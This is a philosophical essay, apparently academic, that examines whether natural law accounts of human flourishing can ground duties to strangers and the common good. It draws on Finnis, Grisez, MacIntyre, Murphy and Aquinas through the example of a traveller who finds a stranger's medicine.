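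The agent's own good can have weight without being the point of morality. Prichard gave it too little. He thought that we have a duty to promote other people's pleasure but no duty of any kind to promote our own, and that every "ought" is a moral one. The philosophers A. C. Ewing and Michael Stocker pointed out that this sort of view implies that I ought to give other people nine units of pleasure rather than enjoy a thousand myself, which Hurka calls absurd. Hurka suggests that Prichard could have added a moral permission to pursue one's own pleasure. It might allow me to take nine units for myself when others could have had ten, but not when they could have had a thousand. Something like this seems right for the traveller, who may surely hear her concert if the bottle turns out to hold hay fever tablets.

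### Flourishing as a standard rather than a motive

A natural law theorist may reply that this objection confuses what makes an act right with what the agent has in mind. A fluent speaker follows the rules of grammar while thinking about what she wants to say. Similarly, we could use an account of human flourishing to work out which acts and traits are good, while the traveller remains free to think about the medicine.

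This deals with the ordinary cases quite well. It also gives the theorist a reason to agree with critics about self-absorbed people. If generosity is part of human flourishing, someone who helps others only to become generous is not yet generous, because generous people want others to be well. So if acting rightly is itself part of flourishing, as the constitutive reading of the perfection thesis holds, making one's own perfection the sole aim can be self-defeating.

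But the traveller might learn the theory. A conscientious person wants to do what is right because of whatever makes it right. If returning the medicine is right because it perfects her, then the better she understands why it is right, the more she will aim at her own perfection. Advising her not to think about this would be odd for a tradition that holds that everyone can know the natural law by reason.

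Prichard complained that Kant never noticed that a test for moral rules must also give the reason for them. A standard of right action can be a sign that an act is right, as a thermometer reading is a sign of fever without causing it, or it can be what makes the act right. If the agent's perfection is only a sign, we still need to know what makes the act right. If her perfection is what makes it right, the wrong-reason objection applies in full. The theorist could avoid this dilemma by saying that the standard is human flourishing in general, including the stranger's, but would then need to explain why the stranger's flourishing gives the traveller any reason to act.

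### Whose well-being gives us reasons?

Murphy's *Natural Law and Practical Rationality* defends what he calls welfarism. As the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, this is the view that our reasons for acting come from goods that are all aspects of human flourishing. Murphy denies that welfarism implies egoism. Egoism adds the claim that only the agent's *own* well-being gives reasons, and a welfarist can reject that claim.

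An agent-relative reason refers essentially to the person who has it. If I promised to visit you in hospital, I have a reason to go that a passer-by doesn't share, because I made the promise. An agent-neutral reason is one that everyone shares. If the stranger's health gives people agent-neutral reasons, then anyone who finds his medicine, including the traveller, has a reason to return it. An egoist thinks that each person's basic reasons are all agent-relative and all refer to that person's own good.

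But agent-relative reasons need not be selfish. If I promise you something, I have such a reason to do it, even if that means giving up a pleasant afternoon. According to Hurka, even Prichard thought that we each have a stronger duty to promote our own virtue than other people's, simply because it is ours. Hurka adds that, for Prichard, we may also have a stronger duty to promote our children's virtue than that of others. So a natural law theorist can say that the traveller has a special responsibility for her own character without saying that the stranger matters only as a means to improving it.

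Murphy allows for both agent-relative and agent-neutral ends, and he thinks that when our end is agent-neutral, it is unreasonable to dismiss or devalue anyone. For example, a volunteer who aims to reduce illness in her town would be unreasonable to leave out the people she dislikes.

Welfarism clearly doesn't imply egoism, but that doesn't show that egoism is false, and Murphy treats it as a rival theory that needs its own refutation. The main question is whether something that is good *for* one person gives anyone else a reason to care about it. Hurka describes two opposite answers from Prichard's time. Henry Sidgwick, Hastings Rashdall and G. E. Moore took "my good" to mean whatever part of the good is located in my life. If they are right, a stranger's health is simply good and is located in the stranger's life, so it's easy to see why others should promote it. Prichard thought that calling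 something "good to" a person only means that it will satisfy or please her. On that account, the fact that something is good to her gives no one a reason to promote it, including her.

Neither answer quite suits natural law theorists. They usually think that what is good for a being depends on its nature, so the good is the being's own in a stronger sense than merely being located in it. But they also think this good gives reasons, so calling something good for a being can't be only a description. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murphy mentions a less popular view, which he calls Platonic and associates with Iris Murdoch and Michael Moore. On this view, things like knowledge and beauty are good in themselves, and human nature only limits which of them we can achieve. This makes agent-neutral reasons easy to explain, but it gives up the idea that the good is fundamentally what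 perfects someone.

If we grant Murphy his agent-neutral reasons, he has a much better answer to the wrong-reason objection. Returning the medicine is right largely because of the good it will do the stranger, as the objector thinks it should be. But this no longer explains the rightness of the act by the traveller's perfection. Even if she does flourish by returning the medicine, that isn't the main reason it is right to return it.

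Some of our reasons may not depend on anybody's flourishing. The review of Murphy's book gives the example of the Amazonian rainforest, whose well-being seems worth promoting whether or not it benefits human beings. The reviewer adds that Christians worship God because God is worthy of worship, not because it makes their lives go well. A welfarist might answer that admiring a forest or worshipping God is itself part of human flourishing, but admiring the forest seems to be good for us because the forest is worth admiring. If so, someone who tries to explain everything worth doing by how it benefits human beings can offer the wrong reason without being an egoist.

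### Finnis on what we grasp when we grasp a good

Finnis's view suggests that the egoist goes wrong earlier, in how he understands the goods themselves. In *Response* (Finnis, 2012), Finnis describes how we come to see that knowledge is good. We feel an urge to ask questions, get some answers, and realise that knowledge is possible. We then see that it is also desirable and makes a person better off. Our attention, he says, is on a kind of state of affairs that we could choose to bring about, not on our own inclinations. He describes such goods as aspects of a possible fulfilment "of oneself and anyone else". So we understand them from the start as good for people like us, rather than starting with what is good for ourselves and then looking for an argument to extend it to others.

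This is a plausible account of how we learn that something is good, but there are two general lessons that one might draw from it:

- Anyone's health is worth protecting, whoever is in a position to protect it.
- Each person has reason to protect his or her own health.

Both apply to everyone alike, but a consistent egoist can accept the second. Finnis needs the first, because only the first gives the traveller an agent-neutral reason to help the stranger.

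A natural law theorist could say that the egoist has added a restriction. When I see that ignorance is bad, I understand something about ignorance in general, not about mine in particular, so anyone who restricts the insight to himself should explain why. This argument has some force, because it is hard to look at a person in pain and believe that only that person has reason to relieve it. But an egoist could reply that we learned the value of knowledge by satisfying our own curiosity, and that we learned that knowledge is good for the person who has it.

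Finnis also addresses the worry that the traveller cares about goods rather than people. He calls reason's first principles "transparent", meaning that whenever we respond to a good, we do so for the sake of the people who can flourish by it. He illustrates this with Shakespeare's "The Phoenix and the Turtle", which he reads as a poem about a married couple who stayed devoted to each other after exile had parted them. Knowledge and friendship can be found in countless people, but the couple were committed to each other, not to just anyone in whom the same goods might appear. If Finnis is right, caring about health as a good already involves caring about someone who can be healthy.

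That answers the motive objection well, but it is less clear that it would move the egoist. Finnis says that living up to such a love takes both an understanding of the goods involved and a wholehearted response to the persons themselves. So someone could apparently understand that health is good for the stranger and not respond. Finnis would call such a person unreasonable, but to show this he needs more than the fact that goods are good for people in general.

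The exceptionless rules that Finnis defends also face the charge of self-regard. The philosopher Peter Geach imagined a virtuous person who won't do some terrible act even to prevent a disaster, because it would wreck her hard-won integrity. Someone may ask her, "Are you the only person to be considered?" and point to her country and her friends. An exceptionless rule against killing the innocent is agent-relative, since it requires each of us not to kill them, rather than requiring all of us to keep such killings to a minimum. Finnis accepts the Socratic principle that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it. He thinks we misunderstand our own choices if we treat them like any other events, to be judged by their consequences.

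He answers Geach's question by saying that the objector relies on integrity too. Anyone who sneers at a woman for protecting her integrity implies that a person of *real* integrity would do whatever was needed to save the others. So the two sides disagree about which act is right, not about whether to put oneself first. This seems correct, but it doesn't tell us which side to take. If the killing would be wrong, the woman who refuses isn't being self-indulgent, and if it would be right, her refusal does nothing for her integrity. We have to know what is right before we can say what her integrity requires, so her integrity can't explain why the act is right.

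### Pruss on loving one's neighbour in every act

In his 2019 post, Pruss asks what follows if we pursue our own flourishing in everything we do. The Bible tells us to love our neighbours as ourselves, so it seems we should also pursue their flourishing in everything we do, which sounds impossibly demanding. We could avoid this conclusion by denying that we always pursue our own flourishing. We could also avoid it by rejecting the commandment, but Pruss is not willing to do that. He also finds it promising to accept the conclusion and argue that it isn't so unreasonable. After all, Saint Paul told Christians to pray constantly, and Kant told us always to treat rational beings as ends.

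Pruss takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. When I buy a coffee, the barista seems to matter to me only as a source of coffee. But human beings are social animals, and the barista flourishes partly by doing a job that serves other people. I contribute to that flourishing by buying my coffee courteously. I don't have to think about this every time, and Pruss suspects that doing so would make me rather proud of myself.

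It is harder to see how we could be pursuing the flourishing of people we have to harm. Pruss considers an employer who turns down a less qualified applicant, and someone who redirects a runaway trolley towards a track with fewer people on it. He says they shouldn't intend the harm and should look for ways to reduce it. He also suggests that it is bad for us to benefit at the expense of people who deserve the benefit more, even if we never find out. So getting a job that should have gone to someone else would be bad for the rejected applicant, and the employer spares them that.

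The suggestion works fairly well for the job but not for the trolley. A man killed on the side track does escape the bad position of having survived at the cost of five other lives. But Pruss admits that surviving in this way may not be bad for him on balance, and few people would say that whoever diverts the trolley is pursuing the dead man's flourishing. Even in the job example, getting the job would be bad for the applicant because it would be unfair, so we can't explain the unfairness by how bad it would be for him.

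The traveller can pursue her own flourishing and the stranger's in a single act, as a good host enjoys the party she gives for her friends. But if she pursued the stranger's flourishing only because we flourish by helping others, he would be a means to her own good. The commandment to love him as herself rules this out, because she doesn't love herself as a means to anything. So if she fully meets Pruss's standard, the objection to her motive no longer applies. But her own flourishing is then only one of her aims, and not the purpose behind all the others, which is a much weaker theory of motivation than the one that prompted the objection.

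### Which readings of the perfection thesis survive?

The causal reading, on which returning the medicine brings about the traveller's flourishing, avoids both objections as long as it is only about effects. An act can benefit us even if the benefit is neither our reason for doing it nor what makes it right. This defence is unavailable to someone who bases all of morality on such effects. Murphy notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia that one might deny that a theory like Hobbes's can account for moral obligation, because its precepts get their force only from our prospects of self-preservation.

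The motivational reading fails if it means that she ought to return the medicine ultimately for the sake of her own perfection. A modest version is still defensible, in which she may also want to be a good person, provided that she would put the stranger's need first if the two conflicted. The wrong-reason objection doesn't affect this version, because the version isn't an account of why the act is right.

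The constitutive reading survives both objections, but only if the act perfects the agent because it is right. In his 1912 paper, Prichard argued against the proposal that we ought to do an act because the act itself is good. He thought we call an act good in itself because of its motive. If the motive was a sense of duty, we must already think that the agent ought to do the act, so its goodness can't be our reason for thinking so. If the motive was a kind desire, such as wanting to help a friend, the act is admirable, but that doesn't show that she ought to do it. One could reply that the act is good apart from its motive, for instance because it is a fitting response to the stranger's need. But then the stranger's need explains why she ought to help, and her perfection consists in responding to it well.

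The remaining reading is the explanatory one. It avoids the motive objection only while the traveller doesn't act on the explanation, and it fails the wrong-reason objection if it means that her own perfection makes her action right. A theorist can widen it to cover the perfection of everyone concerned, so that the stranger's health counts directly. Christian Wolff, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, did something like this when he taught that we ought to perfect other people as well as ourselves. But an egoist will ask why a stranger's perfection should matter to the traveller, and repeating that health is good for everyone doesn't answer him.

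## Can the good of community ground duties to other people?

Some natural law theorists answer the egoist by pointing to a good he can't have alone. Living with others in mutual good will is part of his flourishing as well as theirs, so he can't flourish fully without caring about them. The argument has four steps:

1. Community is part of my flourishing.
2. Community exists only where people will one another's good for its own sake.
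3. So my flourishing requires that I care about other people for their own sake.
4. So I have duties to other people.

Step 1 is the claim that community is a basic good, not just a useful arrangement. George (2017), in *Do Reason and Revelation Guide Us to the Same Good?*, observes that we see the point of doing someone a good turn purely out of friendship, but are baffled by someone who keeps opening and closing a closet door for no further reason. This is good evidence that friendship is worth having for itself. But the argument is meant to cover people who aren't our friends, so "community" has to include neighbours, colleagues and perhaps people we have never met.

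That makes step 2 harder to defend. Friends want each other's good for its own sake, but many groups function with little good will. The more kinds of relationship we count as community, the less plausible it is that they all involve caring about people for their own sake. A defender needs a single sense of "community" that is broad enough for step 1 and demanding enough for step 2.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but it only says that I must care about some people. A man with a devoted wife and three close friends may already have all the community he needs. Step 4 has the least support from the steps before it. My flourishing also requires sleep, but I don't owe it to anyone to sleep. If I have a duty *to* someone, I am answerable to her when I fail in it, and I don't become answerable to her just because caring about her is good for me. It is much easier to show that I have a strong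 reason to treat her well than that I owe it to her.

### Finnis on fellow students, players and friends

In *Friendship as the Primary Purpose of Law*, Moreland (2022) credits Finnis with restoring friendship to a central place in moral, political and legal theory. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, Finnis compares friendship with two relationships that require less concern for the other person. In the first, two students want to hear a tutor who teaches only pairs. They have to arrive together and not keep interrupting, but each may be indifferent to whether the other learns anything. Two people playing a game share more, since they value playing it together, but neither has to care how the other's life goes afterwards.

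Finnis says two people are friends in the full sense when each acts for the other's well-being, for the other's sake, each knows that the other does so, and they coordinate enough of their activities to share part of their lives. He holds that having a friend is a basic part of anyone's well-being. But if I treat the friendship as being for my own sake, it isn't friendship, and I miss the good I wanted. I have to value my friend's well-being for her sake and treat it as part of my own. She has to do the same for me, so I even have a reason to look after myself for her sake. Finnis concludes that self-love requires us to go beyond self-love. Friends learn to judge from a point of view in which both people's good counts, and he thinks the impartial observer imagined by some moral philosophers merely extends what comes naturally to friends.

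This is a convincing account of friendship, and it explains how a good can be mine without my pursuing it selfishly, but it is much harder to extend to everyone. Finnis says that a friend's concern rests on regard for a particular person, not on a principle that entitles a whole class of people to concern. He also follows Aristotle in criticising Plato's proposal that citizens should hold families and property in common. We have limited time and attention, so committing ourselves to some people means turning aside from others, and a friendship spread over a whole city would be watered-down. He warns that friendship can compete with impartiality and distort it.

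Since Murphy treats friendship and community as one good, he could say that neighbours and colleagues have a smaller share of what friends have in full, which would help with step 1. We would still have to say how much goodwill the smaller share involves. Murphy can leave this fairly open because his agent-neutral reasons already give us reason to act for the good of strangers, but an opponent who rejects those reasons needs a fuller answer.

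### Grisez on harmony between persons

Grisez's version starts from a broader good than friendship. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, divide the basic goods into two groups. Life, knowledge and skilled work or play are "substantive" goods, which we can have without choosing anything. A doctor's choices may serve a patient's health, for example, but they are not part of it. "Reflexive" goods are forms of harmony that consist partly of the choices by which we pursue them. They include harmony between persons, which covers living at peace, neighbourliness and friendship.

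This explains well why an egoist can't simply collect the benefits of community. A vaccine works on someone who despises the nurse, but he can't be in harmony with her while he despises her, because his own will would have to be part of that harmony. Grisez and his co-authors say that we can choose whether to be egoists, but not whether harmony is good or whether egoism blocks it.

Grisez (2001), in *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment*, adds that we can discover such a good only through choices we have made, often because they bring us into conflict with someone. He recalls that when he was a child, his father caught him playing with product samples that he had been told not to touch. His father, who was selling the product, took them back without scolding, but Grisez saw that he was sad and understood then that harmony with him was something to safeguard.

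The story is persuasive about fathers and sons, but Grisez already loved his father dearly. Someone without that love might have learned only to be more careful next time. Harmony can also fall well short of mutual good will. Two neighbours who loathe each other may keep the peace for thirty years by never speaking. If that counts as harmony, step 2 is false of it, and if it doesn't, harmony again means something closer to friendship.

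### MacIntyre on giving and receiving

Alasdair MacIntyre, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, approaches community through human weakness. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he argues that to flourish we need both the virtues that enable us to reason for ourselves and those that enable us to acknowledge how much we depend on other people. He says, in a passage reproduced by For Work / Against Work, that we can acquire and exercise both sets of virtues only through "social relationships of giving and receiving", which the norms of natural law govern and partly define.

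Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre's Philosophy of Mercy's Clandestine Work in a Secular World* explains why this care can't be a series of bargains. Our needs are often urgent and hard to predict, so we rely on people who don't calculate what they will get back. MacIntyre criticises Aristotle for admiring a great-souled man who is happy to forget what he has received. Bernacchio (2018) describes networks of this kind of care as non-calculative relationships that help people cope with vulnerability. Virtues such as just generosity, beneficence and *misericordia* (mercy) sustain these relationships, and people who have them treat another person's need as a reason to act.

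*Flourishing in the Rarámuri-Pogótuame* finds an example of just generosity in *kórima*, a practice of sharing among the Rarámuri, an indigenous people of northern Mexico. Enrique Mireles, a Jesuit missionary, says some people wrongly translate the word as "alms". Someone who gives food expects that he too will be in need one day, out in the hills, and that Rarámuri he has never helped will help him. The giver may therefore benefit from the practice even if the person he feeds gives him nothing back.

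MacIntyre makes step 1 much harder to deny. Even a committed egoist learned to speak and reason from people who fed him before he could offer them anything. His account also makes step 4 easier to reach, because a participant in such a network who ignores an urgent need fails by the network's own standards. But if natural law norms partly define the relationships, we can't derive all those norms from the value of the relationships, because we already need some of the norms to say which relationships are of the right kind.

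### Strangers, enemies and people not yet born

In Finnis's full sense, the traveller on the railway platform has no community with the stranger whose medicine she has found. He doesn't know she exists, and he never will if she leaves the bottle on his doorstep without a note. *Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone?* asks whether reasonably pursuing Finnis's seven goods would result in minimally decent treatment for all persons. The traveller's case shows why one might doubt that it would, at least if friendship has to be the main basis for that treatment.

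Finnis can reply that the traveller and the stranger are more connected than they seem. They belong to one species, benefit from a common stock of knowledge and technology, and may well speak the same language. He makes this sort of point about humanity as a whole, and sees no reason to deny that international community would be good. But he also says that community, in the sense relevant to ethics, consists primarily in common action and commitment, and that no amount of other unity can substitute for this. A shared language would make it easier for the two to form a community, but it doesn't follow that they already have one or that she must help to create one tonight.

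MacIntyre has a better reply. According to Church Life Journal, the people who care for us include colleagues, casual acquaintances and total strangers, so the traveller has probably received this kind of help herself. InfoVaticana's *Who is my neighbor?* (2025) reports that MacIntyre also draws on Aquinas's account of mercy as grief at another's affliction, insofar as we consider it our own. Seeing someone's affliction this way means recognising him as a neighbour. On this view, the traveller doesn't have to check whether the stranger already belongs to her community, because she treats him as a member by responding to his need.

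This fits the medicine case very well if she feels mercy. If she feels nothing, MacIntyre can say her character is defective, since a good upbringing forms our affections and sympathies. But to show that this is a defect, he has to say the stranger's need deserves a response, whether or not she makes one. That is plausible, but it means the stranger's need gives her a reason to respond before there is any community between them.

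Enemies are in one way easier to include than strangers. Suppose the name on the label belongs to a man who once lied to get her sacked. She already has a bad relationship with him, so harmony is lacking and she could do something about it. Grisez and colleagues also rule out revenge and deny that a disposition to retaliate out of hostility can be part of true justice. So she may not leave the bottle on the bench to make him suffer. But if she leaves it for the sake of the concert, as she would have left anybody's, she isn't taking revenge. The value of reconciliation then gives her a reason to take it to him, but not a duty.

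Mutual good will with future people is impossible. If the traveller buries a leaking canister where it will poison a well in two hundred years, nobody who drinks the water can ever have felt good will towards her or cooperated with her. Grisez and colleagues' ideal of integral human fulfilment includes future people, but they hold that the ideal gives no new reasons for acting, so it can't provide the missing reason to care about the people at the well. The simplest objection to burying the canister is that it will make people ill. Grisez and colleagues themselves point out that basic goods come with no proper names attached, so we can understand health as a good whoever will have it.

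The distance between people might still affect how much we owe them. Arc of the Universe's *Natural Law Defended Anew* reports that Moschella argues for greater obligations to people close to us, while keeping some obligations to those far away. Community explains the greater obligations well. A neighbour and I may have built up years of trust, and she may reasonably count on me. Community explains much less well why we owe anything to distant people with whom we have no such relationship.

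### Giving up community for music

If no basic good is better than another, as new natural law theorists hold, it seems that someone could accept everything they say about community and still choose to live without it. Imagine a pianist who has no friends, avoids his neighbours and spends his life playing Bach. He agrees that he is missing something, but says that everyone else is too, since a sociable person who never learns an instrument also misses a great deal.

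Grisez denies that incommensurability leaves us free to set whatever priorities we like. He holds that moral norms can exclude an option that offers a real benefit, and that an upright person will give up any instance of a substantive good if promoting it would require an immoral act. Music is a substantive good on his account, as part of aesthetic experience, so the pianist must stop playing whenever it would be wrong to go on. But this doesn't explain how the good of community could make it wrong to go on. Grisez still needs some independent moral norm, such as fairness, to say when community has to come first.

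A more promising reply is that opting out of friendship isn't the same as opting out of all relations with people. The pianist can reasonably decline invitations. But if he plays at three in the morning with the windows open, his choices conflict with those of people trying to sleep, which is more than just going without harmony. MacIntyre would add that the pianist can't be as independent as he thinks, since somebody taught him to play and somebody will have to look after him if he breaks his wrist. He would be ungrateful to deny this, but he could admit it, thank his teacher and still refuse to teach anyone himself. We again need something like fairness to say that he must take his turn at giving.

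The traveller's choice is a much smaller version of the pianist's. She prefers a concert to one act of neighbourliness, rather than giving up community for life. Grisez says that harmony with others isn't at stake in every choice. If it is at stake in hers, that is presumably because she knows the stranger wants his medicine back. But many people want things we could give them, and we don't wrong them all by spending an evening on something else. Her case would look worse if she held that helping strangers never matters, because she would then be denying that community is good at all, which the pianist never did.

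### The cheat whom nobody catches

A free rider wants the benefits of community without the burdens. Suppose the traveller lives in a town where people hand in whatever they find. Someone returned her purse last winter, and her friends think she is very helpful. She leaves the bottle on the bench, goes to her concert and later tells her friends that she looked everywhere for the owner, and nobody finds out the truth.

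Finnis has a very good answer for close friendship. His conditions concern what people actually will, not what they appear to will. If a man is charming to his friend but would sell her secrets for a good price, neither of them has a friend in the full sense, even though he enjoys her company and trust. He lacks part of his own flourishing even if he never notices. By this standard the traveller has damaged her friendships too, because she lied to her friends to keep their good opinion.

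The lie to her friends is the easy case to explain. If she had said nothing about the bottle, she could have gone on caring about them wholeheartedly while ignoring the stranger. Finnis's conditions don't require a good friend to be good to everyone, and most of us can think of people who are devoted to their friends but dishonest with insurance companies. The only community she could then have damaged is the wider one in her town, which may not depend on mutual good will. Finnis says that political community is partly an arrangement between self-interested people, partly a kind of game, and partly an expression of benevolence and gratitude, together with a determination not to be a free rider. To the extent that it is a self-interested arrangement, a cheat who isn't caught still gets all its benefits.

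A wrongdoer with a secret to keep can also lose inner peace, another good on Grisez's list. Inner peace includes harmony between a person's judgments, choices and behaviour, which she disrupts by pretending to be someone she isn't. People with a conscience do suffer this loss. But as Grisez remarks, wrongdoers who want peace of conscience often get it by rationalising and deceiving themselves, and an egoist who thinks there is nothing wrong with cheating doesn't need to.

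In *Flourishing Lives*, Chartier can criticise the free rider more directly. His principle of fairness allows us to treat people differently only if a particular good requires it, as friendship does, or if we are willing to endorse the relevant rule for ourselves and our loved ones as well as others. The traveller was glad to get her purse back, so she can hardly endorse a rule that lets finders leave lost purses where they are. This seems to be the right criticism, because it concerns the people who did their share while she did not, rather than any loss of community she may suffer.

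### Loyal thieves

Community can lead people to treat one another well, as we have assumed so far, but it can also lead them to treat outsiders very badly. Finnis imagines a man who opens and shuts a factory gate for lorry drivers. He and the drivers see each other all day, but they aren't a group because they have no shared aim. They become a group when he agrees to let them in to burgle the factory. Suppose the thieves then become real friends, who visit each other in hospital and would go to prison rather than inform on each other. They seem to have a basic good partly because of the burglaries.

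Grisez and colleagues admit that some instances of the reflexive goods are morally bad. In his later paper, Grisez points out that wicked people value harmony too, and that people seeking "a more perfect union" founded political institutions that included slavery. George similarly gives the example of a man who lies to protect the reputation of a friend who has done something disgraceful. We can understand why he lied and still judge that he ought not to have. So an act isn't right, let alone a duty, just because it serves community.

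Defenders of the argument can say, with Grisez and colleagues, that only morally good community is true and lasting fulfilment. This view is attractive, and thieves often fall out with each other, but some don't. And if "true" community means community that respects what we owe to others, we have to know what we owe to others before we can identify it. The argument was supposed to derive our duties from the good of community, so it can't assume that we already know them.

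They could avoid this circle by judging the gang solely by the value of harmony. The thieves have harmony among themselves but have destroyed it with their victims. On this view their mistake is to treat part of a good as if it were the whole, which is how Grisez and colleagues describe moral error in general. But the thieves will ask why they should want harmony with the factory owner as well as with each other. We can't answer that the wider harmony is a greater good, because on the new natural law view instances of the same basic good are often incommensurable too. We might tell them that they are biased about whose good counts, but Grisez accepts that the principles directing us towards the basic goods can't correct such bias by themselves. We also have to correct our feelings by applying the Golden Rule.

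The traveller might face a mild form of this problem. A friend is waiting for her outside the concert hall and will be hurt if she doesn't come. If she thinks only about which choice serves community, she has more reason to spend the evening with her friend than to leave a bottle on a doorstep, since the evening involves far more mutual good will. Most people would still expect her to ring the friend, explain, and deliver the pills, at least if they are important, because of how badly the stranger needs them.

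### Promoting community, respecting it and not acting against it

There are several ways to respond to a good, and they don't all create the same kind of duty. To promote community is to bring about more of it, for instance by making friends, ending quarrels or welcoming newcomers. To respect it is to recognise its worth when deciding what to do, even if one then chooses something else. To act against it is to set out to damage it, for instance by spreading a rumour to turn two friends against each other. A strict duty here means one that leaves us no choice about when to fulfil it or for whom.

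Promoting community can't be a strict duty in every case. There is always another lonely person to visit, and Finnis is right that every commitment we make to some people takes time from others. We could have a looser duty to do something to promote community over a lifetime, and a person who never did anything would be open to criticism. But that duty wouldn't require anyone to spend a particular evening with a stranger.

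A duty to respect community can be strict, because we can respect any number of goods at once. Chartier says that a morally appropriate act shows regard for all real goods, although we can't and shouldn't pursue all of them at the same time. But respect alone requires very little. The traveller can think warmly of neighbourliness, feel a pang about the stranger and still go to her concert. If such thoughts never affect what she does, we may doubt that she respects the good at all, but we can't tell that from one evening.

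The best candidate for a strict duty is the duty not to act against community. We can at the same time refrain from attacking our relations with friends, strangers and enemies, without giving up every other project. Chartier has a rule of this kind, which he confusingly calls the Principle of Respect. It serves much the same purpose as the last two principles on Grisez's list.

Even this duty seems too broad if it covers every instance of community. A detective might persuade one burglar that another is about to inform on him, deliberately destroying the trust between them to prevent further burglaries. A woman might tell her sister the truth about the sister's violent boyfriend, hoping to end the relationship. Neither seems to do wrong. A theorist could say that these relationships are too corrupt to count as instances of the good, but then the rule depends on a prior view about which communities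 deserve protection. It would be more sensible to forbid attacks on good will between people who aren't wronging anyone, but that rule no longer rests on the value of community alone.

If the traveller pours the medicine away out of spite, she breaks this narrower rule as well as attacking the stranger's health. If she leaves it on the bench, she fails to promote community with him, but she doesn't act against it. So the only strict duty towards outsiders that community seems able to ground doesn't require her to return the bottle.

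Her position would be very different if the name on the label were an old friend's. Finnis's first condition of friendship is that each friend is willing to act for the other's well-being, and she can't meet it if she leaves her friend without heart pills to go to a concert. Nor could she excuse herself by saying that music is a basic good too, because over the years she has given her friend reason to rely on her. Between friends, then, community can ground something close to a strict duty to help. The stranger has had no reason to rely on her, so if she must miss the concert for him too, the explanation has to begin with his need for the medicine.

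## Does the common good have a claim on us beyond our own good?

Aquinas lists society among each person's goods, but he also treats the person as part of a larger whole, and holds that a part naturally loves the good of its whole more than its own private good. If he is right, the traveller and the stranger are connected so long as they are parts of the same whole, even without friendship or good will between them.

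### The hand and the citizen

Aquinas gives a full version of the argument in *Whether an angel by natural love*, an article of the *Summa* on whether an angel naturally loves God more than itself. His principle is that whatever belongs by nature to something else is more strongly inclined towards that other thing than towards itself. As evidence, he observes that a hand goes up without deliberation to take a blow meant for the body. Reason copies nature, he says, so a virtuous citizen will likewise risk death for the city. Since every creature belongs entirely to God, who is the good of all things, he concludes that angels and human beings naturally love God more than themselves.

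Aquinas considers the objection that nature is self-centred, because everything acts to preserve itself. He replies that everything also tends to preserve its species, and that each individual naturally loves the good of its species more than its own. In *Whether out of charity, man is bound*, he adds that a part directs itself to the good of the whole, rather than treating that good as a means to its own. Someone who defends her city only because her house is in it doesn't love the city in this way.

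Aquinas doesn't think that people lose by putting the common good first. *On the Primacy of the Common Good* (De Koninck, 1943) quotes two reasons that Aquinas gives in his discussion of prudence (*Summa*, II-II, q. 47). The first is that nobody's own good can exist without the good of the family, city or kingdom. Aquinas cites the Roman writer Valerius Maximus, who said that the ancient Romans would rather be poor in a rich empire than rich in a poor one. The second is that people are parts of a household and a city, so they have to judge what is good for themselves in light of what is good for the many.

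The point about dependence is generally true, but some people profit from a city's ruin. The point about judgment applies even to them, since it implies that a war profiteer is wrong about his own good, however rich he gets. But this holds only if he is part of the city in roughly the way a hand is part of a body, which is doubtful because a citizen can emigrate and a hand can't live apart from the body.

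Aquinas seems to see the difficulty, since he says that the citizen's readiness to die would be natural "if man were a natural part of the city", which suggests that it is a virtue we have to acquire. Baur, in *Law and Natural Law*, explains that for Aquinas only substances, such as living organisms, are wholes without qualification. A city has a looser unity, which comes from its members' relations to one another and to a shared end. So we can learn little about the duties of citizens from the behaviour of hands. The claim about species is also doubtful, because a bird that risks her life for her chicks is protecting her own chicks, not birds of her kind in general.

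The argument is strongest where Aquinas mainly uses it, between creatures and God, because he thinks creatures owe God their whole existence. It is weaker for citizens, who don't owe that much to their city. To show what citizens owe each other, we need to know what sort of good they share.

### Wine and conversation

Aquinas holds that law always aims at the common good. In question 90 of the part of the *Summa* on human action, he considers the objection that laws direct particular acts, which seem to aim at particular goods. He answers that particular acts can serve the common good as a shared end, even though the common good isn't a kind to which they belong.

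Baur connects this answer with a distinction between two meanings of "common". Something can be common as a shared description, as "animal" is true of every human being. Nothing in the world corresponds to that description except individual animals. Something can also be common as a single cause with many effects. Baur imagines Lily and Grace discussing philosophy over a bottle of wine. Each sip Lily drinks is one Grace can't have, but they share one conversation, and Lily's enjoyment of it takes nothing from Grace's. Victory is a common good of this second kind for an army's soldiers, as justice is for citizens.

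The distinction helps against an egoist who agrees that health is good for everyone but looks after only his own. Health is common as a description, so his health and a stranger's are separate goods, and he can pursue one without the other. He can't divide a city's peace that way, but he may still want it only for what he gets out of it. De Koninck borrows from Aquinas the contrast between a tyrant, who loves the city's good in order to possess it, and a good citizen, who loves it in order to preserve it and will risk his life to do so. De Koninck concludes that loving a common good *as* common requires loving it as something others can share.

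This describes two attitudes very well, but it doesn't show the tyrant that his is mistaken. A man who enjoys swimming in a clean river but doesn't care whether others can isn't wrong about the river. We still have to show that he should care about the other swimmers.

The distinction does clarify what putting the common good first would involve. Aquinas says that a judge who wants a thief put to death because it is just and the thief's wife, who wants him to live, can both have a good will. On Baur's reading, the wife should want justice done and may also want her husband to live, as long as she ranks the second wish below the first. So she doesn't have to stop loving him or share the judge's feelings, but she may not bribe the guards.

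### What is the common good of a town?

Murphy (2005) observes that natural law theorists all base their political arguments on the common good but disagree about what it is. Murphy (2006) sets two conditions for it in *The Common Good*, a chapter of his book *Natural Law in Jurisprudence and Politics*. It must be good, so that there is reason to promote, honour or respect it, and it must have this value for every member of the political community. He thinks the second condition makes Hobbes's view at most a deviant kind of natural law theory. This makes sense, since in a theory based on self-preservation your survival matters to me only as long as it helps mine.

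The main rival accounts are easiest to compare by applying them to a town where people hand in whatever they find:

| Account | What the common good is | In the town | Duty it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Conditions that help members to pursue their own good | Honest habits, safe streets, a lost-property office | To help maintain arrangements that benefit everyone |
| Distinctive | A good of the group itself, which is not just its members' goods | Being a just and well-ordered town | To serve the town as a part of it, even at some cost |
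| Aggregative | The members' own goods, taken together | Each resident's health, friendships, knowledge and so on | To do one's share for the flourishing of all |

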